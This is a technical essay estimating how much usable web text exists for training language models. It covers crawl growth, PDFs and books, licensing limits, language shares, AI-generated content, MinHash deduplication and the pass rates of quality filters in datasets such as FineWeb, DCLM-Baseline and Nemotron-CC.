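Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, based on contradictory evidence. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep publishing new pages. New pages may merely replace the ones that disappear, or Google may cap its index to save money. The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching, so the team treats that figure as an upper bound.

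Common Crawl's recent figures fall near the top of the range. The June 2026 crawl found 479 million new addresses, and the August crawl found about 700 million. At that pace, twelve crawls a year would add about 7 billion addresses, or 9% of the 75 billion in the 2024 count. Those pages would hold 8 to 12 trillion tokens. This measures the crawler's reach more than the web's growth, because a page can exist for years before the crawler finds it.

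An error in the growth rate has little effect on the estimated stock over a few years. Even growth of 10% a year from 2024 to the end of 2026 would add only about a quarter to the stock, whereas the page count is uncertain by a factor of 12. Demand grows much faster than any of these rates, with the compute-optimal token count more than doubling each year.

### PDFs and books

The Common Crawl counts above cover ordinary web pages. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the archive's files, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports, manuals and scientific papers. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 3 trillion tokens made entirely from PDFs. The company, which hosts and publishes open models and datasets, turned to PDFs after it had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's ordinary pages.

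Common Crawl used to cut off files at one megabyte, which left about a quarter of the PDFs in an early 2023 crawl incomplete, compared with 2% of web pages. The engineers tried to download 303 million cut-off files again and retrieved 162 million. Downloads failed much more often for files from older crawls, because the links had died. Together with the intact files, this gave them 1.29 billion distinct PDFs. They ran scanned documents through a model that reads text from images, and processed the rest with software that needs less computing power.

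Deduplication and light filtering then removed more than 66% of the documents. If the removed documents were of typical length, the raw PDFs held about 9 trillion tokens, equal to 7% of the distinct text in Common Crawl.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 1,075,899 scanned volumes from Harvard's library. They contain 248 to 311 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer, or an average of about 230,000 to 290,000 per volume. At that length, even 100 million books would hold only 23 to 29 trillion tokens. Most books are probably shorter than those in a university library, so the real figure would be lower.

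Developers still want printed books. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, reports that a company called ISBNdb offers AI developers scans of printed books in lots of 1,000 to 1 million. It advertises books from before 2022 because they contain no AI-generated text. One bookseller's weekly sales rose from about 20 books to hundreds within a few months. If its books were as long as Harvard's, ISBNdb's largest lot would supply about a quarter of a trillion tokens, under 1% of what the 41-trillion-token run needs.

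### Permission to use the text

Websites can restrict developers from collecting pages that anyone can read. Many have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl and many other crawlers follow these files. Some sites block crawlers technically, and others have terms of service that forbid the use of their text.

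The best-known measurement of these restrictions is from 2024, when Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind C4, an older English dataset made from Common Crawl. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found sites had fully blocked crawling for 5% of the tokens, and terms of service restricted 45%. The best-maintained sources were more likely to have restrictions. If the same percentages held for all of Common Crawl, respecting the blocks would reduce its 130 trillion distinct tokens to 124 trillion, and also respecting the terms of service would leave about 70 trillion.

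New restrictions mostly affect future crawls. Blocking crawlers today does not remove a site's older pages from existing archives, although the owner can ask for their removal. Since 2025, Common Crawl has published a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives. Its crawls have shrunk only slightly, from 2.29 billion pages in November 2025 to 2.2 billion in November 2026. This is weak evidence about the effect of blocking, because a crawler can replace blocked pages with pages from other sites, so the total can hold steady even if the best sources drop out.

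Copyright could shrink the stock of usable text far more than crawler blocking. Most web pages don't include enough information to tell whether their license allows reuse. Developers have relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Rights holders such as the *New York Times* are contesting this in court.

A developer that used only openly licensed text would have little to work with. Common Corpus, the largest openly licensed dataset, contains about 2 trillion tokens, including a large amount of code. Langlais and colleagues list two other large collections, KL3M with 1.2 trillion tokens and the Common Pile with 1 trillion. Together the three contain at most 4.2 trillion tokens, which is less than 1% of the indexed web and about a tenth of the 41-trillion-token run. More openly licensed text exists, since Langlais and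 colleagues describe Common Corpus as far from complete. Much of Common Corpus is also new to developers who rely on web crawls. A comparison with the top 1,000 domains of FineWeb, a popular web dataset, found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped.

The accessible stock depends heavily on whether training on public web pages is lawful without permission. If it is, the stock is close to the full size of the indexed web. If every text needs an open license, the stock is probably a few trillion tokens.

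### Languages

The stock is also very unevenly divided between languages. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites similar figures from W3Techs, which tracks web technology: nearly half of web content is in English, 6% in Spanish, 5% in Japanese and only 1.3% in Chinese.

If Chinese makes up 1.3% of the text, the indexed web holds about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese and the distinct text in Common Crawl holds 1.7 trillion, both before any filtering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, five times the larger figure, so most of them must be text in other languages, code, synthetic data or repeated text.

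The shortage is mainly one of access. China has over a billion internet users, roughly a fifth of the world's total. If they write as much as everyone else, they would account for about 600 trillion tokens in the estimate based on internet users. Much of that text is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which Stan reports do not share data with outside developers. W3Techs also counts websites rather than the amount of text on them, so it understates the share of any language whose speakers write mostly on a few large platforms.

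In June 2026, China's National Data Administration presented a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. These datasets may help with specialized models, but they would not obviously replace the everyday writing that the platforms do not share. Chinese developers can still train on English text, and a model can carry over much of what it learns from one language to another. But English text does not contain enough material on Chinese usage, institutions and local facts.

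Villalobos and colleagues cite a language observatory that puts English at around 20% of web content, far below its share of Common Crawl. If that is right and Common Crawl misses much of the non-English text, the indexed web could be up to 2.25 times as large as they estimate, or about 1,150 trillion tokens. Most of the extra text would be of little use to a developer who mainly wants English.

### AI-generated text

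All these totals count web text as human writing, which was nearly true until 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran the pages through AI-writing detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and texts of known authorship to measure how often they miss AI text.

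In August 2026, about 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains, which many other well-connected sites link to, and 27.5% on the least connected domains, which are mostly small business and personal sites.

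These percentages cover all the pages in a snapshot, old and new. The AI share among new pages must be higher, or the overall share would not be rising. Visokay and colleagues cite research by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can still keep rising towards the share among new pages as old human-written pages disappear.

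Removing pages with AI text is enough to cancel the web's growth since 2024. If the indexed web had grown by 10% a year, the top of the assumed range, it would have reached about 640 trillion tokens by August 2026. Removing 24% leaves about 480 trillion, roughly the amount of human text the web contained in 2024, when AI text was still rare. With no growth, only about 390 trillion would be left. The calculation assumes that pages with AI text are of average length. It probably overstates the loss, because it discards every page that a person wrote and an AI only edited.

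Archives also reduce the loss. Common Crawl keeps copies of pages that have since disappeared from the web, and the text it collected before 2022 is almost entirely human-written. But if at least 24% of newly found pages contain AI text, at most 6 to 9 trillion of the 8 to 12 trillion tokens that Common Crawl gains each year come from purely human pages.

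## What deduplication removes

Crawlers return to the same pages and websites copy from one another, so much of the text in a crawl archive is duplicated. Developers remove the copies before or between their quality filters, and how much text remains depends heavily on the method. In the best-documented case, one method of deduplicating 36 trillion tokens left 20 trillion and another left 4 trillion.

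### Exact copies and near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash of each document, which is a number that depends on every character in it, and drops any document whose hash it has already seen. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses the many web pages that differ only in small details. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) shows two flight advertisements that differ only in the places, the dates and the number of flights a week.

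Comparing every pair of documents would catch these near-copies, but a billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Most developers use MinHash instead, which estimates the similarity of two documents from a short list of numbers for each. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the settings for FineWeb, the web dataset from Hugging Face:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams. The similarity of two documents is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two together.
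2. A hash function turns each 5-gram into an arbitrary but repeatable number, and the program keeps only the smallest number. It does this with 112 different hash functions, so each document ends up with a signature of 112 numbers.
3. The program divides the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket.
4. The program groups duplicates into clusters and keeps one random document from each.

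The sentences "The flight to Basel leaves at noon" and "The flight to Basel leaves at nine" each have three 5-grams. Two of the four distinct 5-grams appear in both sentences, so the similarity is 50%. The table uses four hash functions with made-up values.

| 5-gram | Sentence | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the flight to Basel leaves | both | 31 | 64 | 5 | 73 |
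| flight to Basel leaves at | both | 12 | 45 | 91 | 38 |
| to Basel leaves at noon | first | 58 | 9 | 40 | 66 |
| to Basel leaves at nine | second | 77 | 80 | 22 | 14 |
| Smallest number | first | 12 | 9 | 5 | 38 |
| Smallest number | second | 12 | 45 | 5 | 14 |

The smallest numbers agree for two of the four functions. Each 5-gram is equally likely to get the lowest number, and the sentences agree whenever a shared 5-gram gets it. The chance of agreement therefore equals the similarity, s. All 8 numbers in a bucket agree with probability s⁸, and at least one of the 14 buckets matches with probability

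1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program has a 56% chance of matching two documents that are 70% similar, rising to 77% at 75% similarity, 92% at 80% and 98.8% at 85%. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word document alters five of its 196 5-grams and leaves the two versions 95% similar, so the program is almost certain to match them. Changing five widely spaced words lowers the chance of a match to about 85%, and changing ten lowers it to about 20%.

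Clustering can also group documents that are not similar. If A matches B and B matches C, all three land in one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the developers dropped a document from a large cluster only if it directly matched a better-ranked one.

### Why developers began removing duplicates

Lee and colleagues made the original case for thorough deduplication. They examined four standard datasets, including C4, whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. One 61-word passage about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times in C4. Models trained on such datasets copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Deduplication reduced this copying tenfold, and the models needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. It also removed text that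 appeared in both the training and test data, which had inflated test scores. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) later confirmed that models trained on deduplicated data memorize less, though it notes that no method fast enough for such large datasets catches every copy.

Deduplication removed little text from C4 and a dataset of news articles, where MinHash marked 3% and 14% of the documents as near-duplicates. But C4 comes from a single crawl. Datasets built from dozens of crawls contain many copies of the same pages, so deduplication changes them far more.

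### FineWeb's experiment

Penedo and colleagues started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filters for language, adult content and repetitive text left about 36 trillion tokens of English. The team first deduplicated all the snapshots together, working backwards from the newest. This kept only the newest copy of a page that appeared in several snapshots, and it removed around 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately and compared the two versions by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from each. An appendix to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes several lighter methods that the team applied across all the snapshots after deduplicating each one.

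| Deduplication | Tokens left (trillions) | Share of the 36 trillion | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 100% | Baseline |
| All snapshots together | 4 | 11% | Barely better than baseline |
| Each snapshot separately | 20 | 56% | Clearly better, level with the earlier RefinedWeb dataset |
| Separately, then one page per web address | 5.6 | 16% | No better than separately |
| Separately, then repeated lines removed (three variants) | 2.9–4.4 | 8–12% | No better than separately |

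Keeping only one page per web address removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens, so most copies that survive separate deduplication seem to come from repeat visits to the same pages.

To find out why the smallest datasets did not train better models, the team looked at one snapshot from 2013. Deduplicating all the snapshots together had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. (The paper describes the kept text as 10% of the snapshot, but these counts make it 6%.) The team deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

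The likely reason is that deduplication changes the mixture. A useful page that stays online for years might appear in 50 snapshots, while a spam page that soon disappears might appear in one. If each snapshot is deduplicated separately, all 50 copies remain, so a random draw is 50 times as likely to pick the useful page as the spam page. If all snapshots are deduplicated together, the two are equally likely. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's own account of the project, suggests that the gains come from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that reducing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies to a single page does harm. It adds that better quality filters might reduce this harm by removing the spam.

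An experiment by Li and colleagues fits that suggestion. They deduplicated a tenth of DCLM-Pool twice, once in 32 separate parts and once as a whole, and then applied their quality classifier to each result. Deduplicating it as a whole cut the projected yield for the full pool from 3.9 to 1.3 trillion tokens, but the model's score on the core tasks rose slightly, from 40.6 to 41.7.

Neither experiment shows that repetition is harmless. FineWeb's test models were trained on 350 billion of 20 trillion tokens, under 2%, so their training data included relatively few of the copies. If the dataset held 50 copies of a page, a model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would be trained on that page 50 times.

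### Are heavily copied documents better?

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separately tested how duplicates affect the choice of documents and how they affect training. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, selected in four ways from DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many duplicates.

| Selection | Core score (22 tasks) | MMLU |
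|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Deduplicate the whole dataset, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample whole clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of each document with at least 7 duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The samples in the first two rows are so small compared with the dataset that both contain few copies, but they differ in which documents they include. A document with 20 copies has 20 chances to enter the uniform sample but only one after deduplication. The uniform sample gave the better model, so Fang and colleagues infer that heavily copied documents tend to be of higher quality. The last row is a more direct test. It discards over 96% of the documents, and its model still beats the uniform sample's model on the core tasks, though not on MMLU. The third row shows the harm from repetition itself, because that sample contains about as many copies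 as the full dataset.

The size of the effect depends on the deduplication method. Fang and colleagues also tested a version of DCLM-Baseline deduplicated by the company Zyphra, and the gap on the core tasks shrank from 2.7 points to 0.8. The gap was 1.7 points with a 12-billion-parameter model, and after ten epochs the deduplicated version scored half a point higher.

Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), who describe Zyphra's version in *Zyda-2*, doubt that copied documents are better. Most of the highly repeated text they examined was standard preambles and other website features, and the most frequent duplicate in DCLM was a spam message. Both groups could be right, because the most heavily copied text may be boilerplate while pages with a moderate number of copies are better than average. Fang and colleagues got their best score, 46.1, by ranking documents separately by duplicate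 count and by a quality classifier's score, then using the worse of each document's two ranks. They report 41.7 for ranking by duplicate count alone. That result is hard to interpret because both scores reported for this method are identical to those for full deduplication, which may be a copying error.

### Why small samples overstate the pass rate

Duplicates also distort pass rates measured on small samples. The DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1% of the 670-million-token sample that Mohri and colleagues tested, but only 1.6% of the full pool. The sample held about one in 360,000 of the pool's tokens. If a page in the sample has 100 copies in the pool, the sample has about a 0.03% chance of containing another copy, so deduplication finds little to remove except from enormous clusters of duplicates.

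The share of duplicates grows with the amount of text. When Li and colleagues deduplicated collections of different sizes, they removed 29% of the tokens from a collection of 114 billion and 46% from one of 569 billion. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of the documents in a small version of DCLM-Baseline were near-duplicates, compared with 83% in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

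This growth can account for the full pool's pass rate, which is about 25% lower than the sample's. The heuristic filters kept 13% of the sample, and at that rate they would keep 31 trillion tokens of the full pool. Li and colleagues deduplicated the text in 100 parts, or about 310 billion tokens per part. By their measurements, deduplication removes just under 40% of a collection that size. If the sample had no duplicates, its 2.1% pass rate should fall to about 1.3% for the full pool.

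Duplicates are thus more than enough to explain the gap. The actual drop may be smaller because some of the removed copies were spam that the quality classifier would have rejected anyway. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the pipeline kept about 14 million tokens of the sample, or roughly 12,000 documents of average length. With that many documents, random variation should change the pass rate by only a few percent of its value.

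### Hidden repetition

The 1.6% figure is too high as a measure of unique text, because copies in different parts of the pool escaped deduplication. Li and colleagues found that running MinHash over all of DCLM-Baseline would remove 85% of its documents. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many unique tokens several popular datasets contain, including FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb.

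| Dataset | Human-written tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | about 6 |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser version | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1 |

One pass over DCLM-Baseline is therefore, on average, nearly four passes over its unique text. The unique text left after filtering is only about 0.4% of DCLM-Pool. The pool also contains repeat visits to the same pages, so a fairer comparison is with the distinct text in Common Crawl. The 1.0 trillion unique tokens are about 0.8% of that text, which totals roughly 130 trillion tokens.

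Counting copies as unique tokens understates the required share. With a repetition multiplier of 4, the compute-optimal run for a trillion-parameter model needs 5 trillion unique tokens, or 2.1% of DCLM-Pool. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1 trillion are unique, a fifth of what the run needs. Four epochs on it would go through the unique text about 15 times. If passes beyond the fourth added nothing, the run would need 19 trillion tokens with the same rate of duplication, or 7.9% of the pool. Later passes do add something, so the true figure is between 2.1% and 7.9%.

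The same problem affects FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues describe its 15 trillion tokens as enough for compute-optimal training of a model with over 500 billion parameters, which takes about 10 trillion tokens. If the later filters didn't change the rate of duplication, FineWeb has only about 3 trillion unique tokens, and the model would be trained on each one more than three times on average. That is probably acceptable, but it leaves little room for further epochs.

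Small experiments can easily miss the harm from duplicates. Tokpanov and colleagues found that deduplicating DCLM and FineWeb-Edu made little difference in their initial tests, but they warn that this may not hold for larger models, which memorize more readily. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) supports the warning. In its experiments, repeatedly drawing training data from limited pools of documents did mild damage to small models but rapidly increasing damage to larger ones. It also found that as models get larger, their response to documents with the same meaning becomes more like their response to exact copies. MinHash misses most paraphrases, so even a fully deduplicated token count may overstate how much new text a large model gets.

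Developers can count unique text correctly and still get the benefit of favoring widely copied pages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a dataset of European Portuguese, keeps one document from each cluster of copies and gives it a sampling weight that rises with the size of the cluster, up to a cap for very large clusters that are probably spam or boilerplate.

For languages with little text, deduplication can leave too few tokens to train a model without repetition. *Agaram 2.5B* first estimated, by exact matching, that 45 billion tokens of native Tamil were available. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 18.6 billion, or 15.9 billion without sentences that also appeared in other sources. The planned training run needed about 29 billion Tamil tokens, which was 64% of the first estimate but 156% to 182% of the later ones, so it had to repeat text.

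## What share of web text passes quality filters

The pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline keeps 1.6% of the tokens in DCLM-Pool. Deduplication accounts for only a small part of the loss, and the language filter, fixed rules and quality classifier remove far more. Other developers use mostly the same steps but keep anywhere from under 1% to roughly 5% of the raw crawl, mainly because they set different thresholds. A pass rate therefore depends more on how strict the developer chose to be than on how much good text the web contains.

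### Extracting the text

A crawled page is HTML code that mixes the main text with menus, cookie notices and scripts. A program called an extractor picks out the main text, and the large open datasets rely on three of these programs. Trafilatura, used for FineWeb, has elaborate rules and is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as paragraphs. Resiliparse, used for DCLM-Pool, has simpler rules and runs much faster. JusText, used for Nemotron-CC, divides the page into blocks and keeps or discards each one based on its length, its links and how many common words, such as "the" and "of", it contains.

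*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, ran the same pages through all three extractors and filtered each version with the DCLM-Baseline pipeline. Of 7.85 trillion tokens, 193 billion remained with resiliparse, 135 billion with trafilatura and 124 billion with jusText. The pass rate for the same pages therefore ranged from 1.6% to 2.5% depending on the extraction step, which many papers describe in only a sentence.

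Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. This is probably because an extractor that leaves in a menu or drops a list changes what the later filters measure, which can move a page near a threshold to the other side.

This suggests an easy way to get more text, which is to run all three extractors and keep every page that passes in any version. The researchers compared this with loosening the classifier's threshold, using a pool of 15.7 trillion tokens and models with 7 billion parameters.

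| Extractor and share of documents the classifier kept | Tokens left (billions) | Pass rate | Core tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% | 386 | 2.5% | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse, top 15% | 540 | 3.4% | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650 | 4.1% | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three, top 11% of each | 565 | 3.6% | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three, top 11% for resiliparse and 15% for the others | 662 | 4.2% | 47.6 | 50.8 |

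The last row has 71% more text than the first, and the model trained on it does equally well on the core tasks, though it scores two points lower on MMLU. Loosening the quality cutoff to get nearly as much text from resiliparse alone lowers the MMLU score by more than five points. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Across the full pool, 71% more text would raise DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 to 6.5 trillion tokens, or 2.7% of DCLM-Pool. That is above the 2.1% that a compute-optimal trillion-parameter model needs with a repetition multiplier of 4. But some of the extra text is duplicated, and a second round of deduplication cut the gain to 58%. Most of DCLM-Baseline is also hidden repetition, with only 1.0 trillion unique tokens. If the unique text also grew by 58%, it would reach about 1.6 trillion tokens, a third of the 5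 trillion the model needs.

No text extractor gives the highest yield in every pipeline. Su and colleagues chose jusText for Nemotron-CC because, with their filters, it yielded 1,380 billion tokens from 13 Common Crawl snapshots, compared with 994 billion for trafilatura. In the DCLM pipeline, however, jusText yielded the fewest tokens.

Extraction can also damage the text of a page that passes every filter. JusText, for example, generally drops tables. Li, Gardner and colleagues collected pages with informative tables, trained models on a mixture that was 20% this text, and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9 when the pages were extracted with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. *Dripper* (2025) describes an extractor that is a small language model, and reports that models trained on its output beat those trained on trafilatura's. Developers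 of the largest open datasets still use rule-based extractors, which take less compute to run on billions of pages.

### Language filters and fixed rules

After extraction, a program can test every document using little computation. Mohri and colleagues measured several such tests on the same sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. They applied each of the first three filters in the table separately to the raw sample.

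| Filter | What it requires | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | A high enough score from a small language-identification model | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Few duplicated lines, paragraphs or word sequences within the document | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two occurrences of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with" | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | The three tests above and several similar ones | 13% |
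| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | The rules, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The English filter removes the most text, but it selects for language rather than quality, so it rejects a Spanish encyclopedia article and can pass an English spam page. The full pipeline keeps 7.4% of the English text in the sample (2.1 divided by 28.2). If English has the same share of the full pool, the pipeline keeps 5.6% of the English text there.

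These filters overlap heavily. If the first three worked independently, they would keep 28.2% × 45.3% × 50.4% = 6.4% of the text. All the rules combined keep twice that, even though they include further tests. Part of the overlap occurs because the stop words are English, so much foreign text fails both the stop-word test and the English filter. But the stop-word test is a weak check on language. At least 22% of the tokens are in documents that pass it and fail the English filter. "Of" is also a Dutch word, "have" is also a Danish one, and many foreign pages contain scraps of English. The remaining rules keep 46% of the text that passes the English filter.

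Li and colleagues counted the documents lost at each stage for the full pool. The next table lists their counts alongside token figures. The first row uses the token figure from the sample above. The middle row uses the 24 trillion tokens that *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gives for DCLM-RefinedWeb, the text that enters the classifier. The last row uses the final size of DCLM-Baseline.

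| After this stage | Documents left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 19.9% | 13% |
| Deduplication | 13.7% | 10% |
| Quality classifier | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The two columns differ because document length varies. The English filter removes about half of the documents but nearly three quarters of the tokens, probably in part because the tokenizer splits non-English text into more pieces. The classifier keeps a tenth of the documents it receives but 16% of the tokens, because the documents it keeps average about 1,360 tokens, compared with about 880 for all the documents it receives. Reading "top 10%" as a share of tokens therefore underestimates the yield by more than a third.

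Deduplication removes 23% of tokens, which also matches the relative gap between the pass rates of the small sample (2.1%) and the full pool (1.6%).

### What the rules cost

Each rule removes text to improve quality, and *The FineWeb Datasets* measures both effects. FineWeb's developers first tried the rules behind the older C4 dataset. The rule that deletes every line not ending in a punctuation mark gave the largest improvement of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The developers left it out and kept the other C4 rules, which together removed about 7%.

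They then looked for cheaper substitutes. They already had a better and a worse version of one 2013 snapshot from their deduplication experiment, so they computed over 50 statistics for both and looked for values that were more common in the worse text. This gave 16 candidate rules, and after training models on the results they adopted three:

- Drop a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens).
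- Drop it if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.5%).
- Drop it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%).

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. With the C4 rules, they reduced FineWeb from 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.

Rules of this kind do not separate useful text from useless text very well. Su and colleagues extracted 1,804 billion tokens from their 13 snapshots, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 127 billion of them as high quality. A standard set of rules, plus a filter that removes text to which a simple language model assigns low probability, then cut the total to 1,380 billion and the high-quality part to 104 billion. The filters removed 18% of the high-quality text and 24% of everything else, which is only slightly better than deleting documents at random.

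The team therefore stopped applying these filters to text that its classifiers rated highly. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, exempting that text raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5 and left the average on the other tasks about the same. This fits Reflection's finding that standard rules would have deleted most of the mathematics and code pages in Beam's dataset.

### How a quality classifier works

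The last filter is usually a quality classifier. DCLM uses fastText, a simple and very fast method that averages learned vectors for a document's words and word pairs, then converts the average into a score between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad. The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad half was a random sample of web pages that had passed the rule-based filters. Many of those pages must have been decent, but the method only requires them to be worse on average than the good examples, and they were. The team then used the classifier to score the whole pool and kept the top 10% of documents.

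The choice of good examples made a large difference. With 7-billion-parameter models, this recipe scored 41.0 on the core tasks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Keeping the top 15% instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7. The training budget was tiny by the standards of leading models.

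More elaborate methods did worse than fastText. In a comparison using smaller models, filtering with rules alone scored 27.5, and adding fastText raised the score to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful, instead of using fastText, gave 28.6. Ranking pages by how many other pages link to them gave 26.1, lower than the rules alone.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on grades instead of examples. Its developers had the AI model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. They instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school material, because otherwise it favored highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time. They kept the pages with a predicted grade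 of 3 or higher.

FineWeb-Edu, the educational pages selected from FineWeb, contains 1.3 trillion tokens, 8.7% of the full dataset. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The selection has far more text on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel, so the filter may well reject a novelist's blog or a good restaurant guide.

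FineWeb-Edu's 8.7% pass rate is a measurement of the crawl, since a crawl with more pages graded 3 or higher would have a higher rate. The DCLM team chose its 10% rate in advance, so the same rule would keep a tenth of any collection of text, regardless of quality.

### Yields compared

The published yields in the third column of the next table have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable across datasets. The last column divides each dataset's unique tokens by the roughly 130 trillion tokens of distinct text in Common Crawl, which makes the datasets more comparable.

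| Dataset | Human-written tokens (trillions) | Share of its starting text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Share of distinct Common Crawl text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.6% of 240 trillion raw tokens | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| FineWeb | 15 | 42% of 36 trillion English tokens that passed basic filters | about 3 | 2% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 8.7% of FineWeb | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser version | 5.4 | 36% of FineWeb | 1.1 | 0.8% |
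| GneissWeb | about 10 | 67% of FineWeb | not published | – |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 | raw total not published | 4.4 | 3.4% |

The comparison is still rough because DCLM-Baseline contains no pages from after 2022, the FineWeb figure is an estimate from its deduplication experiment, and the 130 trillion tokens are in all languages while the datasets are in English.

FineWeb kept an estimated 4% to 7% of the tokens in the raw crawl. This assumes that its 96 snapshots had two to three billion pages each, at DCLM-Pool's average of 1,200 tokens per document, for a total of 230 to 350 trillion tokens. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a newer dataset, for which one snapshot went through rules and deduplication much like FineWeb's, with no quality classifier. About 200 billion tokens remained, or 6% to 8% of the snapshot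 on the same assumptions. The paper also puts FineWeb's current size at over 18.5 trillion tokens.

*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) kept 67% of FineWeb because the team wanted to improve its quality while keeping at least 10 trillion tokens. They considered FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline too small for the main stage of training a large model. They removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, then combined several weak signals of quality. Two fastText classifiers, one of them DCLM's, scored each document. A readability formula added the number of words to the number of words of up to three letters, then divided by the number of sentences, so long-winded pages scored badly. Good science and medical writing also scores badly on this test, so the team set a more lenient threshold for those subjects. Models trained on the result beat models trained on FineWeb by an average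 of 2.73 percentage points over 11 benchmarks. The team notes that stricter settings would give a smaller and better dataset.

Nemotron-CC has over four times as much unique text as DCLM-Baseline, but much of the difference comes from keeping text that a stricter pipeline would discard. Su and colleagues sorted their text into five grades according to how much each helped a partly trained model. The top grade held 12.6% of the tokens and the second held 11.5%. Together they contain about 1.1 trillion tokens, almost the same as the amount of unique text in DCLM-Baseline.

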